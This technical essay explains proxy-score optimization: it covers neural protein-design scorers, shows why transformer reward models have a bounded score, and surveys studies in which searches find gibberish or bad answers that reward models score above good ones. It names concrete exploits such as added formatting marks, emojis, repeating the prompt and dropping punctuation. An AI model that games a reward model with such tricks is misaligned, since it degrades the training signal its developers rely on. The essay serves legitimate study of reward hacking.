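The team compared four kinds of model. The linear model adds up a separate contribution from each position in the protein. The fully connected network can also represent interactions between positions. The convolutional network detects patterns anywhere along the sequence, and the graph network detects patterns among positions close together in the folded protein. The team also built two ensembles from 100 convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. One ensemble scored each protein by the median of the 100 networks' predictions, and the other used the score that 95 of the 100 networks exceeded.

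To design new proteins, Fahlberg and colleagues used simulated annealing, a variant of hill climbing that sometimes accepts a worse step. Each step swapped one or more of the current mutations for others, keeping the total number fixed. The search accepted every improvement, and it accepted a drop of size Δ in the score with probability e^(−Δ/T). The temperature T fell from 1,000 to 0.00001, so late in the search nearly every drop was rejected. The team ran at least 500 searches for each model at each of six distances from natural GB1: 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mutations. For each model and distance, they sorted the results into 41 groups and kept the highest-scoring design from each group. There were eight models, counting three convolutional networks separately, which gave 8 × 6 × 41 = 1,968 designs.

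They then had yeast cells make the designed proteins and display them on their surface. One fluorescent label marked cells that displayed the protein, and another marked cells whose protein bound antibody, which is the function the networks had learned to predict. Yeast tends to destroy badly folded proteins before they reach the surface, so display is a rough sign of folding.

| Scorer | Designs with 5 or 10 mutations | Designs with 20 or more mutations |
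|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | nearly all bound better than natural GB1 | mostly failed to bind or display |
| Single convolutional, graph | some bound, few strongly at 10 mutations | many displayed, but they rarely bound |
| Ensembles of convolutional networks | about as good as the linear model | a few bound at 20 mutations |

All the models could therefore extrapolate somewhat, to 2.5 to 5 times as many mutations as they had seen in training, before most of their designs stopped working. The search had picked the distant designs because the networks scored them highly, so by then a high proxy score no longer reliably meant a high gold score. An earlier study of the networks, *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data*, had found a similar pattern in just five designs. Only the one closest to the training data was soluble,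 as a working protein should be.

The convolutional and graph networks failed, but some of their designs still appeared to fold despite having 40 or 50 mutations and sharing very little of their sequence with natural GB1. One graph-network design with 40 mutations displayed more than twice as strongly as the natural protein. Fahlberg and colleagues suggest that because most of GB1's positions affect folding and only a few touch the antibody, most harmful mutations in the training data disrupted the fold. On this account, the networks learned general rules of folding but little about the binding surface. If so, the search was selecting for folding, a real property of proteins that happened to accompany high binding in the training data.

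Part of the difference in display may come from a yeast enzyme that cuts unfolded proteins at particular sites. The linear and fully connected networks more often produced designs containing those sites. Display therefore depends on more than folding, which complicates the comparison between architectures, but the enzyme doesn't explain why distant designs that did display failed to bind.

The search followed its training data closely, so even the successful designs improved on what the training experiment measured, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted. In more careful tests, all five selected designs with 5 or 10 mutations gave a stronger binding signal than natural GB1, but they reached half their maximum binding at nearly the same antibody concentration. Fahlberg and colleagues think that the designs release the antibody more slowly, and that the training experiment had favored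 slow release over strong binding at equilibrium.

### Why accurate predictions did not guarantee good designs

Neural networks can predict fitness well when the test sequences resemble the training sequences. In Wagner (2024), *Genotype sampling for deep-learning assisted experimental mapping*, several kinds of network explained more than 90% of the variation in a measured landscape of over 260,000 protein genotypes. About 1,000 training sequences were enough to reach 90% of that performance. The best results came from sampling the training sequences at random, which spreads them over the whole landscape. In design, however, the search deliberately leaves the region with data. *D-LIM*, a 2026 paper on gene interactions, notes that researchers typically don't expect neural networks to extrapolate beyond their data.

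Fahlberg and colleagues also tested their networks on existing measurements of 121,174 variants with four mutations. All the networks were less accurate on these than on variants with one or two mutations, although their rankings were still somewhat informative. The graph network was the best at finding the 100 fittest variants, and the linear model had the weakest correlation with the measurements. The order was roughly reversed in the design experiment, where the linear model easily beat the graph network at 5 and 10 mutations. A good result on a fixed test set therefore didn't show which scorer would remain reliable when used to guide a search.

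One reason is the number of candidates. There are about 2 × 10^23 ways to make 10 mutations in a protein with 55 variable positions, so a search can find rare errors that a list of 121,174 variants is unlikely to contain. The search also favours overestimates. Suppose 1,000 distant sequences are all equally useless, and the network's score for each is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring sequence will appear to be about 3.2 points better than it is, even though the errors average zero. Flexible networks have more ways to make such errors, which may partly explain why the simpler ones did better here. Fahlberg and colleagues emphasize a different reason, which is that the effects of mutations near natural GB1 mostly add up, as the linear model assumes.

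Methods for offline design, which means designing from a fixed set of past measurements, try to keep a search from going where the scorer is unreliable. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, begin with a generative model, which can produce sequences and calculate how likely each one is, and train it on known sequences. In each round the method draws new sequences from the current model, gives each a weight, and retrains the model on the weighted sequences. The weight of a sequence x is

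[p_start(x) / p_now(x)] × P(value of x exceeds γ),

where p_start is its probability under the original model and p_now its probability under the current one. The last factor comes from the scorer, which must report a range of plausible values as well as a best guess. The threshold γ adjusts from round to round according to the values of the sampled sequences.

Suppose that sequence A has a 90% chance of exceeding the threshold and is now 100 times as likely to be generated as at the start, while sequence B has a 30% chance and is only twice as likely. Dividing each chance by the increase in likelihood gives weights of 0.009 and 0.15, so B has about 17 times as much influence on the next round. This resembles the KL penalty in policy training, because both discourage moving far from the original distribution. If the scorer is confident and wrong about a distant sequence, only dividing by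 the increase in likelihood protects the search.

### Whether the learned landscapes were smoother or higher

In the GB1 experiment, where the searches ended depended on the model. Searches against the linear model tended to end at the same few sequences, as one would expect on a smooth landscape with one peak. For designs with 5 mutations, they converged so strongly that the team had to shorten the searches to get 41 different results. Searches against the fully connected network behaved similarly. Searches against the graph network ended at widely scattered sequences, and Fahlberg and colleagues infer that its landscape had many separate peaks, though searches that run out of time or reach a plateau can also scatter. Still, training a network on natural data doesn't guarantee a smooth landscape with a single peak.

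Even networks with the same architecture learned different landscapes. The 100 convolutional networks agreed closely for sequences within two mutations of natural GB1, where training data constrained them. They diverged more and more beyond that, where their predictions depended heavily on their random starting weights. Some predictions were too extreme to be plausible. Scores far from natural GB1 may be too high or too low, but hill climbing will tend to find the ones that are too high.

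All of these searches kept the number of mutations fixed, so they couldn't show where a climb without that limit would end. The linear model is the additive case described earlier, so barring ties it has a single peak, which steepest ascent reaches in at most one step per position. If the model predicts that a mutation would help at most positions, that peak lies dozens of mutations from natural GB1. Before stopping there, the climb would pass through the distances at which most of the tested designs no longer bound the antibody.

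## Whether a neural scorer's output can grow without limit

The GB1 searches changed proteins of fixed length, so a highest score had to exist. A text can keep getting longer, as could the molecules whose estimated log P rose with every added carbon atom. Whether a neural scorer's output can keep rising in the same way depends on the network's operations, especially the last few. Some common kinds of network have no upper limit on their output, but many reward models built on recent language models do, because they rescale their internal state just before computing the score.

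### Networks made of straight pieces

A neuron in a simple network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Two such neurons with a single input x might compute

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 3).

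Below x = 1 both neurons output zero, so f = 0. Between 1 and 3 only the neuron with the weight of 2 is active, and f = 2x − 2. Above 3 both are active, and f = x + 1. The output is 4 at x = 3, 11 at x = 10 and 1,001 at x = 1,000. Neither neuron switches on or off again above 3, so the slope stays at 1 and the output grows without limit.

Larger ReLU networks work the same way. For a given set of active neurons, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. With N neurons there are at most 2^N patterns of activity, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, with one such formula in each. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region stays inside it.

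The ray from the origin through any input x consists of the points βx for all positive β. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't return to one it has left. After finitely many crossings it stays in one region, where the output is βs + c for some constants s and c. Unless the slope s is zero, the output grows in magnitude without limit as β increases.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this fact to explain why image classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. A classifier computes one output per class and converts these into probabilities. Hein and colleagues proved that along almost every ray the probability of some class tends to 1, provided that no two classes have exactly the same slopes in any region. They consider this condition very weak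 and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant. For a network with one output, the corresponding condition is that no region is flat. The two-neuron example violates it, since f is flat everywhere below x = 1.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) covers a case closer to a reward model, which has a single output. Its network uses one output f to choose between two classes, with confidence σ(|f|). Confidence is high when f is far above or far below zero, so the output can grow in size along every ray and still have an upper bound. Changing the weights in the example to give ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 3) produces an output that rises to its maximum of 2 at x = 3 and then falls without limit as x increases.

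A ReLU network's output is unbounded above exactly when it grows without limit along at least one ray in input space. If the network has no bias terms, a single input with a positive score is enough, because multiplying an input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

### Whether a text can move along a ray

All of this assumes the input can grow. Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Text has a similar limit. A language model looks up each token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers, in a finite table, so no edit to the text can multiply an embedding by 10.

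Longer text can get around this limit for some networks. Suppose a scorer adds up the embeddings of all the tokens and feeds the sum into a ReLU network. Repeating a text n times multiplies the sum by n, so repetition moves the network's input along a ray. If the output rises along that ray, more repetition always gives a higher score. If the scorer averages the embeddings instead, repetition doesn't change the score.

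Other networks have bounded output even when their input can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compare the input with a set of stored points and add up terms of the form α·e^(−γ·distance²). Far from every stored point, all the terms approach zero, so the output does too. The output can never exceed the sum of the positive weights α.

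Kristiadi and colleagues keep the ReLU network but replace the weights of its last layer with a normal distribution over possible weights. For a single feature φ whose weight has mean μ and variance v, their approximation replaces the output μφ with

z = μφ / √(1 + (π/8)·v·φ²).

With μ = 2 and v = 0.5, z is 1.83 at φ = 1, 4.40 at φ = 10 and 4.51 at φ = 1,000, where the original output would be 2,000. The uncertainty about the weight is fixed, but the uncertainty it causes in the output μφ grows in proportion to φ, as μφ itself does, so far from the data the two cancel and z levels off. The method works on a network that is already trained, and it doesn't change which of the two classes the network predicts.

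### What one normalization layer does

Most large networks include layers that rescale their internal values. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value, then divides by their standard deviation. The lists (10, 20, 30) and (1,000, 2,000, 3,000) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the layers that follow receive the same numbers.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how this affects inputs far from the training data. They analysed an idealized case, in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent on a squared-error loss runs until it converges. In that case the prediction for an input x, averaged over random starting weights, has a simple form:

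average prediction = c₁Θ(x, x₁) + c₂Θ(x, x₂) + … + c_nΘ(x, x_n).

Here x₁ to x_n are the training inputs, and the training data determine the coefficients c. The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another.

In a fully connected network without normalization, with ReLU or a similar activation, Θ(x, x_i) can grow without limit as x moves away from the data. The terms for different training inputs might cancel, but Ziomek and colleagues show how to construct a finite training set for which the terms don't cancel, so the average prediction is unbounded. This doesn't establish how often ordinary data behave this way.

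Adding one normalization layer anywhere in such a network changes the kernel. Θ(x, x) then stays below some constant C for every possible x, which also keeps Θ between any two inputs within C. The prediction is a finite sum of bounded terms, so it has a bound for every finite training set. If there are n training inputs and no label is larger than Y in size, the argument gives

|average prediction| ≤ n·C·Y / λ,

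where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training inputs. It is close to zero when some training inputs are nearly interchangeable. The formula that Ziomek and colleagues print has a square root over C·Y/λ. That can't be right in general, because doubling all the labels doubles the prediction, but the bound is finite either way.

The bound is finite but can be very large. With 1,000 training inputs, C = 1, labels no larger than 5 and λ = 0.01, it is 500,000, or 100,000 times the largest label. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that they derived it for the worst case and that it may be loose for typical data.

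Their experiments suggest that ordinary normalized networks level off much sooner. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons to fit a one-dimensional sine wave, straight line or parabola, using five random seeds for each setup. They compared a plain ReLU network with versions that had normalization before every hidden layer, only the first, or only the last. Outside the training range, the plain network's output continued in a straight line, roughly following the trend at the edge of the data. The outputs of all the normalized networks quickly flattened out, and the position of the normalization layer made little difference.

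They also tried a more realistic problem, predicting a structural property of proteins from nine measured features. The networks trained only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. All of them explained between 58% and 60% of the variation on proteins of familiar size, but on larger proteins the normalized networks explained about 50% and the plain network 31%. The plain network made more extreme predictions. The normalized networks' errors also grew with protein size, though more slowly, so a bounded output is not necessarily accurate.

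The theorem doesn't transfer directly to reward models because no real network is infinitely wide, the result concerns the average over random starting weights, and reward models are trained on comparisons with a different loss. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that the guarantee depends on the training process. Some networks with normalization layers can produce outputs larger than any given number if one considers every setting of the weights that minimizes the training loss, including settings that gradient descent would never find. For a reward model built on a language model, a simpler argument needs no assumption about width or training.

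### The cap on a transformer's score

Current language models are transformers, which Hein and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, is not piecewise linear. Neither is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that Hugging Face's documentation lists as the default activation for Llama 2 models.

Each block normalizes its input but also adds its result to the unnormalized state, so the state can still grow from block to block. Nothing bypasses the final normalization, however. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *llama3*, the model applies root-mean-square (RMS) normalization to the transformer's output, then a final projection that produces a value for every token in the vocabulary. A reward model replaces this projection with a linear layer, usually called the head, that has one output.

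RMS normalization divides by the typical size of the values without subtracting their mean. *Llama 3 Source Code* gives the formula, which for a state x with n entries is

y_i = g_i · x_i / √(mean of x² + ε).

Each g_i is a learned multiplier called a gain, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The head then computes the score r = w·y + b, where w is a list of n weights and b is a bias. Three steps give a cap on r:

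1. Before the gains, the squared length of the normalized state is n times (mean of x²) / (mean of x² + ε). This fraction is below 1, so the length is at most √n.
2. The gains stretch the state by at most the largest gain in absolute value, G, so the length of y is at most G√n.
3. The product w·y can't exceed the length of w times the length of y.

Therefore

r ≤ |w| · G · √n + b.

For example, the four-entry state (3, −1, 1, 1) has a mean square of 3, so normalization divides each entry by √3 and gives (1.73, −0.58, 0.58, 0.58). If all gains are 1, the bias is 0 and each head weight is 0.5, then |w| = 1, the score is 1.15 and the cap is 1 × 1 × √4 = 2. Multiplying the original state by 1,000 does not change the score. The score reaches 2 only if the state points in the same direction as the weights, as (1, 1, 1, 1) does.

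The cap does not depend on the prompt, the length of the text or what the earlier layers do. There may be no text that produces a state pointing exactly along w, in which case the highest score any text can get is below the cap.

One widely tested model has this form. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, of which an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 performed best. Skywork's example code loads that model and its predecessor through a standard Hugging Face classification class, with the number of outputs set to 1. For Llama models, this class returns the head's raw output without squeezing it into a fixed range. The head has no bias term, so b = 0.

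The cap's value depends on the trained weights, which anyone can read from the published model. *IMPLEMENTING LLAMA MODEL ARCHITECTURE* lists a width of n = 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, so if every gain and |w| were 1, the cap would be √4,096 = 64. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) report average scores on this model of about 17.5 for good reference answers and 43.8 for optimized gibberish, which would be about 27% and 68% of this illustrative cap.

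The percentage of the cap that a text reaches is the cosine of the angle between its normalized state and the head's weights, so 27% corresponds to about 74 degrees and 68% to about 47 degrees. A state pointing in a random direction would typically score within one or two percentage points of zero, so a good answer is far from random but also far from the cap.

The cap depends heavily on the assumed weights. By default, Hugging Face draws a new head's weights at random with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 4,096 weights, this makes |w| about 1.28 and the cap about 82, before training changes either the head or the gains. The same scores would then be 21% and 53% of the cap.

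Many other reward models probably have a cap for the same reason. Of the eight earlier open reward models in Liu and colleagues' main comparison, five are based on Llama 3 or 3.1, judging by their names. Some reward models use a head with extra layers. Their scores are still capped if the final normalization stays in place and the head is a continuous function, but the formula above no longer gives the cap's value. If a scorer adds up a separate score for every token, normalization doesn't cap the total, because each extra token can increase it.

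### Rounding limits the number of improvements

A cap alone doesn't guarantee a peak when the text can grow forever, as in the earlier example f(x) = 1 − e^(−x). But because a computer stores scores with limited precision, only finitely many scores are possible under the cap, so at least one text has the highest score.

Skywork's loading code uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring numbers in this format are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32, and 0.25 apart between 32 and 64. Suppose a hill climber starts at a score of 17.5, accepts only higher scores, and faces the illustrative cap of 64. It can accept at most 116 improvements up to 32 and another 128 up to 64, or 244 in total, regardless of the text's length.

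Rounding also creates plateaus. If an edit would raise the score from 40.00 to 40.05, the rounded score stays at 40, and a climber that accepts only improvements rejects the edit. Higher precision would reveal many more small improvements. The architecture sets the cap, but the limit of 244 comes partly from the number format.

### Why training stretches the scale

For fixed weights the score has a cap, but training changes the weights. The Bradley–Terry loss introduced earlier, −log σ(r₁ − r₂), keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows and never reaches zero. Suppose a network ranks every training pair correctly (researchers then call the data separable for that network). Doubling all its scores doubles every lead and lowers the loss on every pair. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite scale minimizes the loss.

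The table shows this for three pairs in which the preferred answers lead by 1, 2 and 3 points. The last column assumes that the cap starts at the illustrative value of 64 and that only |w| grows.

| Scores multiplied by | Leads | Average loss | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.163 | 64 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.049 | 128 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15 | 0.002 | 320 |

A network can also increase its leads by turning the states of preferred answers towards w and those of rejected answers away from it. This doesn't raise the cap, and the gain is limited because a state can't do better than point exactly along w. Increasing |w| has no such limit. The cap is compatible with Ziomek and colleagues' result about weights that minimize the loss because each setting of the weights has its own cap, but there may be no cap that covers all of them.

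The growth slows quickly because each pair's gradient shrinks as its lead widens. If a single pair's lead is one adjustable number that starts at 0 and is trained with gradient steps of size 1, it reaches about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and only about 13.8 after a million. Real training stops long before the loss can fall no further, so the final scale depends partly on the learning rate and when the developers stop.

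Disagreement among annotators and weight decay can also limit the scale. If nine out of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the loss for that pair is lowest when A leads by log 9, or about 2.2 points. But when each pair appears in the data only once, a large network may be able to fit even the mistaken labels, and then training still favors a larger scale. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step. Hein and colleagues used it in all their image classifiers because it reduces overconfidence. In the example with one adjustable number, their weight decay of 0.0005 would stop the lead at about 5.8.

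A reward model's scores can grow in scale without changing its measured accuracy. During data collection, Liu and colleagues picked the version of their reward model that most often ranked human-checked pairs correctly, and that accuracy stays the same if all scores are multiplied by 5. Hill climbing is also unaffected, since the same neighbours still score higher. In policy training with a KL penalty, however, multiplying the scores by 5 has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by 5, so the policy moves further from the original model unless the developer adjusts the penalty.

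Training also does little to push the scores of good answers toward the cap, because a lead of 10 points already brings the loss on a pair down to 0.00005. In the illustrative case, scores can range from −64 to 64, so good and bad answers can be 10 points apart near the middle of the range, far below the cap. The training comparisons don't determine which texts, if any, receive the higher scores. A hill climber can't exceed the cap, but the texts that score between the good answers and the cap may be ones that no annotator ever compared.

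## Bad outputs that reward models score highly

Even when a score has a cap, nearly every output below the cap could still have a higher-scoring neighbour, as the argument's second step claims. Research on a similar question about image classifiers, which began in 2013, found that tiny changes to almost any picture can greatly change a network's output. Most of the theory from that research assumes inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Text can't change by less than one token, so the results apply only in part. Three recent studies of texts that reward models overrate give more direct evidence.

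### Small changes that add up

Suppose a scorer is linear, so that f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n, where each x is the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 and each w is a fixed weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far such a score can rise if no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε. The best change brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight, so

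rise in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the score rises by 10, although no pixel has moved by more than 1% of its range. If each pixel instead goes up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical change in the score is then ε·m·√n, or 0.1, a hundred times less.

Random noise is a poor guide to the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise as large as the adversarial changes, and these networks still misclassified 86% or 90% of adversarial images, depending on the kind of noise. A network trained without noise misclassified 89%.

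A linear scorer fits the second step of the argument exactly. The same change raises the score for any input until the pixels reach their limits. Like the additive scores discussed earlier, it has a single peak, which is the image with each pixel fully bright or fully dark according to the sign of its weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are designed to behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. They tested this by moving every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each input value. With ε = 0.25 on images of handwritten digits, this single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

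Later measurements cast doubt on near-linearity as the explanation. If it were right, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that in trained networks they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. The effect can still occur, because the score can keep rising along a path even if its slope changes many times. But the slope at the start is then a poor guide to how far the score will rise.

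A neural network doesn't need to have such upward steps either. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that deep networks, unlike linear models, can represent functions that stay constant around every training example, but ordinary training may not produce such a network.

### Networks with random weights

Theorists have proved the strongest results for networks with random weights, as they are before training. Let d be the number of input values and |x| the input vector's Euclidean length. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. In most of them, following the gradient for a distance of roughly |x|/√d flips the sign of the output. With 10,000 input values, that is about 1% of the input's length, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

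In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) removed the limits on width and proved that one step along the gradient is enough to find an adversarial example. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input.

Proofs for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial inputs exist when the first layer is random and convolutional, whatever layers follow. The proof doesn't provide a way for a hill climber to reach them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) shows that a single gradient step finds one with at least 95% probability. This result assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on how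 much the layers widen, and smooth activation functions.

Their proof shows how such a network can have no peak near a given input. In outline, it establishes three facts, each with high probability:

1. The output at the starting input is at most a in size.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. Anywhere within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most C/3.

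The gradient's length is then at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it uphill or downhill for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a and so enough to flip the sign. If a = 3 and C = 1, moving a distance of 6 changes the output by at least 4. The gradient would be zero at a smooth peak, so there is no peak within that distance of the starting input.

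The proof doesn't cover trained networks or inputs further away, where peaks may exist. Montanari and Wu cite a related result for trained two-layer networks, but it requires the number of training examples to be at most √d, where d is the number of input values. With 10,000 input values, that allows at most 100 examples.

### Many peaks inside a small box

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran a many-step search on trained image classifiers. The search climbed the classifier's loss on the correct label, where a higher loss meant a worse mistake. It could change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, which confined it to a box around the original image. For several images, they started 100,000 climbs from random points in the box and ran each until the loss levelled off.

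The climbs levelled off after a few steps at very similar loss values, with no outliers, but their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. The box therefore held many separate peaks of similar height. A linear function would have had only one peak, at a corner of the box, so these networks were clearly not linear at this scale.

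It's hard to say how many of these peaks would remain without the box, because a climb stops at the box's edge even if the loss is higher beyond it. Mądry and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out isolated peaks with much larger values, but suggest that gradient-based methods would rarely find them.

### What changes when the input is text

Every small change to an image has an opposite. If slightly darkening a pixel lowers the score by 0.01, brightening it by the same amount raises the score by about 0.01. An image can therefore be a peak only if the score is flat around it to a first approximation or has a sharp kink there, or if pixels are at their minimum or maximum values.

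Proofs that the gradient is large near an input don't rule out peaks among texts, because a token swap that lowers the score may have no opposite swap that raises it. Suppose a text consists of one token, its score equals the token's embedding, and the vocabulary's embeddings are the numbers 1, 2 and 3.5. The slope is 1 everywhere, but the token with embedding 3.5 is a peak because no token has a larger embedding.

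Small gains can also add up in text, to some extent. If every position in a 100-token text had a token swap that raised the score by 0.1 points, and the swaps didn't interact, making all of them would raise the score by 10 points. But even one swap can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a tiny change to every pixel leaves a picture looking the same. A text that scores higher after a swap may be better, worse or equally good, so researchers who look for adversarial texts also need a gold score, a human rater or a trusted reference answer to judge the text's quality.

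### One-token answers and short strings

Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. In all ten, most tokens scored low and a few scored far higher. In the model with two billion parameters, the average was about −5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.4, while the best token scored 4.56, seven standard deviations above the average. A large share of swaps from a typical token raise the score, but only two out of about 256,000 do so from the third-best token, and a hill climber that tries 1,000 random swaps there has less than a 1% chance of finding either.

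On the same model, the team's token-swapping search reached 9.05 with two tokens and 9.45 with three. On a related question without the single-word request, one search on a longer string ended at 9.68 starting from meaningless filler, and another ended at 9.34 starting from an ordinary answer. The winning strings were mostly on topic but ungrammatical, with emojis and formatting marks scattered throughout.

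The two-token result contained the same word as the best single token, with formatting marks around it. These marks raised the score by 4.5 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap means people would prefer the marked version 99 times in 100, which seems implausible. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. For this question, the tendency was statistically significant in eight of the ten models, and in five after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. Replacing a rare word with a common one may therefore raise the score without improving the answer.

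The second token added 4.5 points, the third added only 0.4, and the longer strings scored little higher than the three-token one, so the score doesn't appear to keep growing with length. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ and the team had limited computing power. The team also didn't compare the strings with full answers written by a person or a language model, so the figures don't show how much higher than good answers a search can score.

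### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for two Skywork reward models with eight billion parameters each, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. They ran two searches against each model, guided only by its scores, and the searches ended in obvious gibberish. For each of 100 prompts, they sampled eight outputs from each search and compared them with an answer from OpenAI's GPT-5. As a control, they scored strings of 2,048 random tokens. The table gives average scores, which are on a different scale for each reward model.

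| Text | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Gibberish from search A | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Gibberish from search B | 43.8 | 14.8 |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 outputs of search B and 97.6% of those from search A outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. On the Qwen-based model, the shares were 92.9% for search B and 97.9% for search A. Search B's 26.3-point lead over GPT-5 on the Llama-based model implies that people would prefer the GPT-5 answer about four times in a trillion.

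None of the random token sequences beat the GPT-5 answers, so the Llama-based model doesn't simply reward unfamiliar text. Before any optimization, Search B's outputs had an average score of −18.2, and only about 1% of them beat GPT-5's answers. High-scoring gibberish is therefore a small fraction of all gibberish, and a search needs many rounds of feedback to find it.

The score didn't rise steadily with length either. Zhang and colleagues truncated the outputs of search A on the Llama-based model at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the pieces. The shortest pieces averaged below zero, and the average stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers up to 1,792 tokens. It then jumped from about 7 at 1,792 tokens to above 30 at 2,048. If each token had added a little, as each carbon atom does to penalized log P, the average would have climbed gradually.

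Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high score depends on a long enough sequence. But they trained the search only on scores for complete outputs, so nothing pushed the scores of unfinished ones upward. The jump may instead depend on how the text ends, or on a few tokens near the end. Either way, part of one of these texts is little help in predicting how high the whole will score.

The experiment shows how far the reward model's scores can rise above those of good answers, and that a search can reach such scores without access to the model's internal workings. It doesn't show that single-token improvements lead from a good answer to the gibberish, because the search trained a language model rather than editing a text. Any path of single-token edits between the two might pass through texts that score worse than both.

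### Bad answers on which reward models disagree

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* searched only readable or partly readable text for answers that the target reward model scored above a language model's average answer and that a second reward model scored low. People then compared each of these answers with an ordinary one. An attack succeeded if the target model scored the answer from the search higher but the human judge preferred the ordinary one.

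| Target model | Search for disagreement | Long training on the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion parameters | 79% | 18% |

The figures in the last column come from a policy trained on the target model's score for three times as many steps as gave the best results. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, the researchers found that answers from such training were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. So raising the score doesn't always lead quickly to bad answers. Bad answers with good scores exist near ordinary ones, but a search that aims only for a high score may miss most of them.

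The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. The bad answers that one Nemotron model scored highly did not get high scores from the other. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models rank the same 7,500 or so things, people and ideas, and found an average rank correlation between two models of 0.55, where 1 means the same order. A high point for one model may not be one for another, as one would expect if many of these high points come from errors rather than quality.

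Disagreement between models is only a rough guide to quality. In the gold-model experiment, it was almost uncorrelated with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05). For answers from the adversarial search, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. The method also can't find answers that both models wrongly score highly. The search failed after two rounds of retraining the reward models on the answers it found, though other searches might still succeed.

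Llama 405B, a large language model used as an alternative judge, counted only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, while human judges counted 83%. The researchers suspect that adversarial answers can also fool language models that act as judges, so a gold score from another model may understate the problem.

### Whether a search that stops has reached a peak

The results from Zhang and colleagues fit "peak out of reach" better than a score with no ceiling. Nothing in their experiment suggests that the score is unlimited, and the cap described earlier rules that out for the Llama-based model. A search with a limited budget ended far above the scores of GPT-5's answers, and on each reward model one search stopped well below the score the other reached. The comparison used only one GPT-5 answer per prompt, and the best of a thousand good answers would score higher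 than a typical one. But on the Llama-based model, the gap between the search's result and GPT-5's answers was larger than the gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens.

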